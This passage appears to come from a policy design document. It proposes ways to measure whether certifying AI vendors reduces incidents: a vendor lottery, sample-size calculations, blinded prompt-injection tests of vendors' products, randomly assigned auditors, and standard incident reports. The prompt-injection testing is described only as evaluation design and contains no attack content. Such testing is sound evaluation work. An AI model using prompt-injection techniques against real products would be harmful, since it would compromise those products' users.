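Researchers should compare all the vendors in the first group with all those in the second, including those that missed their deadlines. If they compared certified vendors with uncertified ones, the careful vendors that certified early would bring back the selection effect. The count should begin soon after the lottery, because vendors may fix problems while they prepare for an audit. Vendors in the second group may also start preparing during the first year, which would make certification look less effective than it is.

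If 20% of vendors have an incident in a given year, detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 vendors in each group, by the formula used for security breaches. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take 10,800 in each group. A lottery of 2,000 vendors could therefore show whether certification reduces common incidents, but it would probably miss an effect on rarer, serious ones.

Attack tests would give a clearer answer sooner. The ministry could hire one team to try the same number of prompt injections on every vendor's product, without telling the team which vendors were certified. Suppose certification reduces the average success rate from 5% to 4%, and measured rates vary between products with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The number of products needed in each group is

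n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 1² ≈ 390

The team should keep some of its test attacks secret so that vendors can't prepare for them. The ministry would still need incident reports to find out whether products that resist more test attacks cause less harm in use.

Once the second group certifies, no uncertified group remains for comparison. The ministry could still measure the effect of repairs if it also assigned auditors at random, because some auditors are stricter than others. Suppose strict auditors require major repairs from 40% of their clients and lenient ones from 10%, and 8% of strict auditors' clients later have an incident, compared with 9.5% of lenient auditors' clients. The extra repairs affect 30% of clients and reduce incidents by 1.5 percentage points overall, so each affected client's risk falls by an average of 5 points. This assumes that strict auditors differ only in the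 repairs they require. Detecting the difference reliably would also require about 5,600 clients for each kind of auditor, so results might take several years. In the meantime, back-checks like those in Gujarat could identify auditors whose findings are inaccurate.

This works only if every vendor reports incidents by the same definitions. A report should identify the product and its model version, who found the problem, what harm followed, and which certificate covered the system at the time. Near misses should be counted separately. Researchers should also look separately at incidents discovered by customers, outside researchers or the police, since these depend less on a company's own monitoring. If certified vendors reported more incidents themselves but outsiders discovered fewer, the most likely explanation would be that the vendors had become better at noticing problems and also had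 fewer of them.
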